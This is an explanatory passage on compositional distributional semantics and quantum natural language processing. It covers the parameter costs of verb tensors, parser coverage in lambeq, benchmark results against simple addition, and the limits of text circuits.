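A verb's tensor is harder to learn than to store. If a program fits the tensor to observed sentence vectors, each sentence provides 300 equations, one for each entry of its vector. Determining the tensor's 27 million entries therefore takes at least 90,000 different pairs of subject and object for that one verb. *A Factorized Model for Transitive Verbs in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2016) calls the excessive number of parameters the main limitation of this approach.

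Researchers therefore use smaller substitutes. Milajevs, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Neural Word Representations in Tensor-Based Compositional Settings*, compared several, and *Collaborative Training of Tensors for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2016) uses another, the last in this table:

| Representation of a transitive verb | Numbers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
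| full tensor | 27 million | nothing |
| sum of subject–object products | 90,000 | a common space for all sentences |
| the same sum, with the subject index copied | 90,000 | any information on an axis where the subject is zero |
| the verb's own context vector, multiplied by itself | 300 | the difference between the verb's subjects and its objects |
| sum of 50 simple products | 45,000 | verbs that need more than 50 products |

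The last method writes the verb as

verb = Σᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ,

so that a sentence means

Σᵣ (aᵣ · subject)(cᵣ · object) bᵣ.

Each term multiplies a pattern in the subject by a pattern in the object, much like a neuron in a bilinear layer. If noun vectors have length N and sentence vectors have length S, a verb with R terms needs R(2N + S) numbers instead of N × N × S.

Using too few terms distorts a verb's meaning. In the earlier table for "chase", dogs chase cats nine times as often as they chase dogs, while cats chase dogs twice as often as they chase cats. A single term makes the rows proportional, so if the row for dogs stayed correct, cats would also chase cats nine times as often as they chase dogs. Two terms are enough for that table, but nobody knows in advance how many a real verb needs. The patterns are also harder to read than a summed table, where a reader can trace each cell back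 to particular sentences.

*Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) argues for quantum circuits partly because learning large tensors on ordinary computers takes so much computation. A wire of nine qubits has 512 dimensions, so a circuit on three such wires could specify a verb tensor with about 134 million entries using a few hundred angles. This is another shortcut, because so few angles can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible tensors. Experiments so far have usually used one qubit per wire.

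### Getting the diagram right

Every diagram starts with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar. Many recent experiments use Bobcat, the default parser in lambeq. Lambeq is an open-source library from Quantinuum that turns text into diagrams and diagrams into trainable models. Bobcat relies on a trained transformer, so even a model whose wiring is known depends on a black box to parse its text.

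In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical NLP Classification with Compact Semantic Representations*, Hassan, Zhao and Metawei (2026) ran the Bobcat parser on 5,452 short factual questions from the standard TREC collection. It produced diagrams for 99.6% of them, but failed on some, including "what bird can swim but can't fly?" The 99.6% includes any wrong diagrams, so it measures coverage rather than accuracy.

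Longer texts are much harder. In *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts*, Colin Krawchuk, Nikhil Khatri and colleagues at Quantinuum tested a new lambeq program for drawing text circuits. They used passages from books with a simplified vocabulary and compared the program with the one from 2023:

| Text | 2023 program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences of 5–10 words | 59.9% | 88.8% |
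| 5 sentences of 10–30 words | 9.8% | 85.5% |
| 40 sentences of at least 25 words | failed | 2 of 3 |
| 100 sentences of at least 10 words | failed | 22 of 78 |
| 150 sentences of at least 10 words | failed | 1 of 21 |

The longest text the new program converted had 6,410 words, or about 13 pages, and took an hour and 41 minutes. Nearly all the failures happened because Bobcat could not produce a diagram for some sentence, and one such sentence makes the whole text fail. Even a parser that failed at random on only 1.3% of sentences would get through a 100-sentence text only about 27% of the time, which is close to the 22 of 78 in the table.

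A wrong diagram is more dangerous than these failures, which are at least obvious, because every later step works normally. If the parser reads "big dogs and cats" as saying that only the dogs are big, no path leads from "big" to the cats' wire, and a no-influence argument proves that "big" can't affect any answer about the cats. That proof is faithful to the model's computation, but if the writer meant that both are big, it is wrong about the text, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

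The new program also deletes some connections on purpose. If the links between words form a loop, it removes the longest link, which in one of the paper's examples is the one between "hard" and "read". To save qubits, users can also tell it to drop nouns that a text rarely mentions. Krawchuk and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence story in which Alice buys a blue bike that has a large basket, and then "puts her groceries in it". Keeping only nouns with at least two mentions removes the basket and the groceries, so the model can't answer questions about either.

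That example also seems to contain a mistake. The software that links mentions apparently linked the final "it" to the bike, whereas most readers would put the groceries in the basket. If "it" had been linked to the basket, the basket would have two mentions and stay in the diagram. A person can spot this mistake in a three-sentence diagram, but few would find it in a diagram of 13 pages. Krawchuk and colleagues accept that the diagrams of long texts are hard to interpret.

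### When addition did better

The first accuracy tests of DisCoCat compared its similarity scores with human judgments. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, started with the noun–verb pairs that Mitchell and Lapata had used. They then wrote 200 new pairs of subject–verb–object sentences, such as "table show result" and "table express result", and had 25 people rate them. Milajevs and colleagues later tested seven grammar-based methods with three sets of word vectors.

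The scores below are rank correlations. A model scores 1 if it puts the pairs in the same order as people do, and about 0 if its order is unrelated to theirs. The 2014 figures are the best for each method with any of the three sets of vectors:

| Test | Addition | Multiplication | Grammar-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, verb with subject | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2011, verb with subject and object | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
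| 2014, verb with subject and object | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2014, similarity of whole sentences | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The second and third rows use the same sentences, but Milajevs and colleagues averaged people's ratings before comparing them with the models, which removes some of the disagreement between people. The rows therefore don't show that the methods doubled in quality within three years. In 2011, people agreed with one another at 0.62 on these sentences, far above any model's score.

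Grammar helped most when the nouns determined what the verb meant. In "system meets specification", for example, "meets" should be closer to "satisfies" than to "visits". Adding word vectors beat every grammar-based method at judging the similarity of whole sentences, with all three sets of vectors, even though addition gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same vector.

Milajevs and colleagues also ran two larger tasks, detecting paraphrases and labeling what people were doing in telephone conversations, such as asking a question. They left the grammar-based methods out of both because these could efficiently handle only sentences with a fixed structure. Adding word vectors works for any sentence, and it detected paraphrases with 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for the best system of the time.

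### Results on ordinary datasets

A later design made it possible to train on tens of thousands of texts. Harvey, Yeung and Meichanetzidis (2023), in *Sequence Processing with Quantum Tensor Networks*, represent each word by a small quantum state. A learned box merges two neighbouring states into one, and merging continues until a single state remains, which a final box classifies. Bobcat's analysis can determine the order of merging, but so can a pattern that ignores grammar, so the experiment tests whether grammar helps:

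| How the model combines words | Clickbait headlines | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| by grammar | 99.5% | 72.8% |
| in reading order | 99.4% | 74.3% |
| in a balanced tree | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| in a sliding window of four words | not reported | 76.8% |

On the headlines, the model that followed grammar got about three more of the 3,165 test items right than the model that followed reading order. On the reviews, it scored four percentage points below the sliding-window model. Harvey and colleagues had not expected grammar to help with sentiment. They also trained a sliding-window model on a set of 50,000 film reviews. It reached 88% accuracy, which they describe as comparable to recent baselines, with three learned numbers per word and 11 in the rest of the model.

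The design also gave up part of what makes DisCoCat readable, because a verb is no longer a process that acts on its nouns. The most accurate grammar-based version uses the same learned box for every merge, whatever the words are, so a reader can learn little from the box's label about what it does.

Models closer to the original DisCoCat have done worse. *Applying QNLP to sentiment analysis in finance* (Stein, Christ and colleagues, 2023) tested models on about 1,000 short sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "Inflation fears rattle markets". An LSTM and a partly quantum version of it exceeded 80% accuracy after 20 passes through the training data. The researchers gave DisCoCat an easier task by removing the neutral sentences, leaving only positive and negative ones. After 100 passes, which took about 82 hours, DisCoCat was barely better than chance.

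Llinas and Chrisochoides (2026), in *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences*, worked on the same task. They enlarged the dataset with longer sentences that a language model had simplified. Their best average accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 52.1% for the short sentences alone. A program that always answered "positive" would probably have done better, since about 57% of the enlarged dataset is positive, judging by the proportions in the original data.

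The strongest recent result comes from a classifier that doesn't use grammatical structure. Hassan and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each TREC question into 384 numbers, compressed these to the five combinations that best separate the six types of question, and passed those to a five-qubit circuit. The accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary classifier that used all 384 numbers. They drew grammatical diagrams for the questions but didn't give them to the classifier. They call this kind of hybrid the standard approach, because DisCoCat's circuits become too deep for longer sentences.

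Text circuits have done well on a small task. Krawchuk and colleagues trained them to decide whether three-sentence paragraphs were about food or IT, a longer version of the task that Lorenz and colleagues ran on five qubits. They reached 93% test accuracy with 300 paragraphs. To get one answer from many nouns, they added a learned box that corresponds to no word in the text. It merges all the nouns' wires and has a separate version for each number of nouns.

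### Writing text

Every model described so far classifies texts or chooses between given answers. No published grammar-based model appears to have been trained to generate open-ended text.

An ordinary language model can predict the next word from whatever comes before it, but a grammar-based model needs a sentence's diagram before it can compute anything. In *Functorial Language Models*, Toumi and Koziell-Pipe (2021) partly solve this by removing one word from a finished diagram and predicting it from the rest. In "dogs ___ cats", the two nouns select one cell from each transitive verb's table. The cell for "chase" contains 0.9. If the cell for "feed" contained 0.1, and these were the only two verbs, softmax would give "chase" a probability of about 69%.

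This method requires knowing that the missing word is a transitive verb and how the rest of the sentence fits together. A program writing a sentence from scratch would also have to choose the structure. Toumi and Koziell-Pipe suggested adding a grammar that assigns probabilities to structures, and left sentence generation for later. Harvey and colleagues sketched another method for circuits that ignore grammar, but did not build it. It would run a classifier backwards. One would enter a label such as "clickbait" at the end of the circuit and random states at each merge, then read off the words at the beginning.

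Text circuits have a similar problem with longer answers. To answer a yes-or-no question, a program can compare the text with "yes" and "no", which takes two calculations. Comparing the text with every ten-word string from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would take 10³⁰, so the program would need a way to build an answer piece by piece, as ordinary language models do.

Quantum models that predict words are still tiny. One of the datasets in *Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware* (2025) has a 24-word vocabulary and 200 training sentences like "man sees small dog on table".

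### The cost of running a circuit

Building grammar into a model doesn't necessarily make it need a lot of computation. In the design of Harvey and colleagues, each merge turns two wires into one, so an ordinary computer only has to handle a few wires at a time, and the computation grows in proportion to sentence length. Wider wires are more of a problem, since each extra qubit per wire multiplies the upper bound they give on computation by 8, or by 64 if the boxes discard information.

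Text circuits differ because every person or thing keeps its wire to the end. If few people interact, a computer can work through separate groups one at a time. In a dense story, where most sentences connect two people, it has to track all their combinations together. Duneau and colleagues therefore expect the computation needed for exact simulation to grow exponentially for large circuits. With one qubit each, 50 fully connected people require 2⁵⁰ complex numbers, or about 18 million gigabytes at ordinary precision, and each additional person doubles the memory needed.

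Someone who wants only the diagram's guarantees can avoid this cost by using neural networks as the boxes, which do without the tensor product.

### What more investment could change

Some of the other limitations have already eased without any change in the theory. Thanks to a better algorithm, the share of five-sentence texts that a program could convert rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 85.5% in 2025. Stein and colleagues attribute the 82 hours to software that could simulate circuits only on ordinary processors, and they warn against concluding that DisCoCat is the worse method. In the same year, Harvey and colleagues trained their models on more than 25,000 headlines by processing many sentences at once.

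It is harder to say how much accuracy would improve. Researchers trained weight-sparse and ordinary transformers on the same task and found that the sparse ones need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. There is no such figure for grammar-based models because nobody has trained a grammar-based model and an ordinary language model on the same large body of text.

More investment would not shrink a full verb tensor, remove the need for a diagram before the calculation starts, or make idioms compositional. Advocates mostly reply that they aren't trying to replace chatbots. Duneau wants models that are useful for a restricted part of language, in tasks where people need to check the answers. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise describes quantum language processing in the near term as a way to develop methods and run controlled tests, not as a competitor to large models.

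This is a reasonable aim, but it makes the choice of task crucial. Duneau expects the built-in structure to help only if the rules that solve a task are the same rules that build the model. This may explain the results on film reviews, because the grammar of a sentence doesn't determine whether its writer liked the film. Text circuits did well on questions like who followed whom, which grammar largely determines.

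Large language models might also take over tasks that grammar-based models do badly. Llinas and Chrisochoides used them to shorten financial sentences, which averaged 18 words, before parsing with Bobcat. The most effective instructions cut the average circuit from 23 qubits to fewer than six, and Bobcat could parse 91–99% of the rewritten texts, depending on the language model and its instructions. But the rewriting also changed the meaning of some sentences. For example, "Stock market has been performing exceptionally well, driving up investor confidence" became "Stock market has been performing well." Any explanation based on the circuit then applies to the rewritten sentence rather than the original.

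Llinas and Chrisochoides found that splitting long sentences into several short ones preserved more of the meaning, according to an automatic measure. But accuracy fell below 50%, and training took more than seven hours, compared with one hour for the original short sentences. They present these results as exploratory, and the setups they compare differ in several ways at once.

It might be better to have a language model draw the diagram from the unedited text. The model should be able to handle many sentences that Bobcat rejects, and it could use knowledge of the world to work out what "it" refers to. A simple program could check that the types in the diagram cancel correctly, but not that the diagram shows what the writer meant. The built-in guarantees would therefore still cover only the steps after the diagram is drawn.

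A language model that can draw the right diagram may usually be able to answer the question as well, in which case the circuit would add work without adding capability. It would still make the answer follow from the diagram by known steps, whereas a language model's own account of an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. This is worth the extra work only when the diagram is easier to check than the answer. A reader can find Andrew in a three-sentence story without a diagram, but one might help a lawyer work out which of twenty companies owes what to whom.
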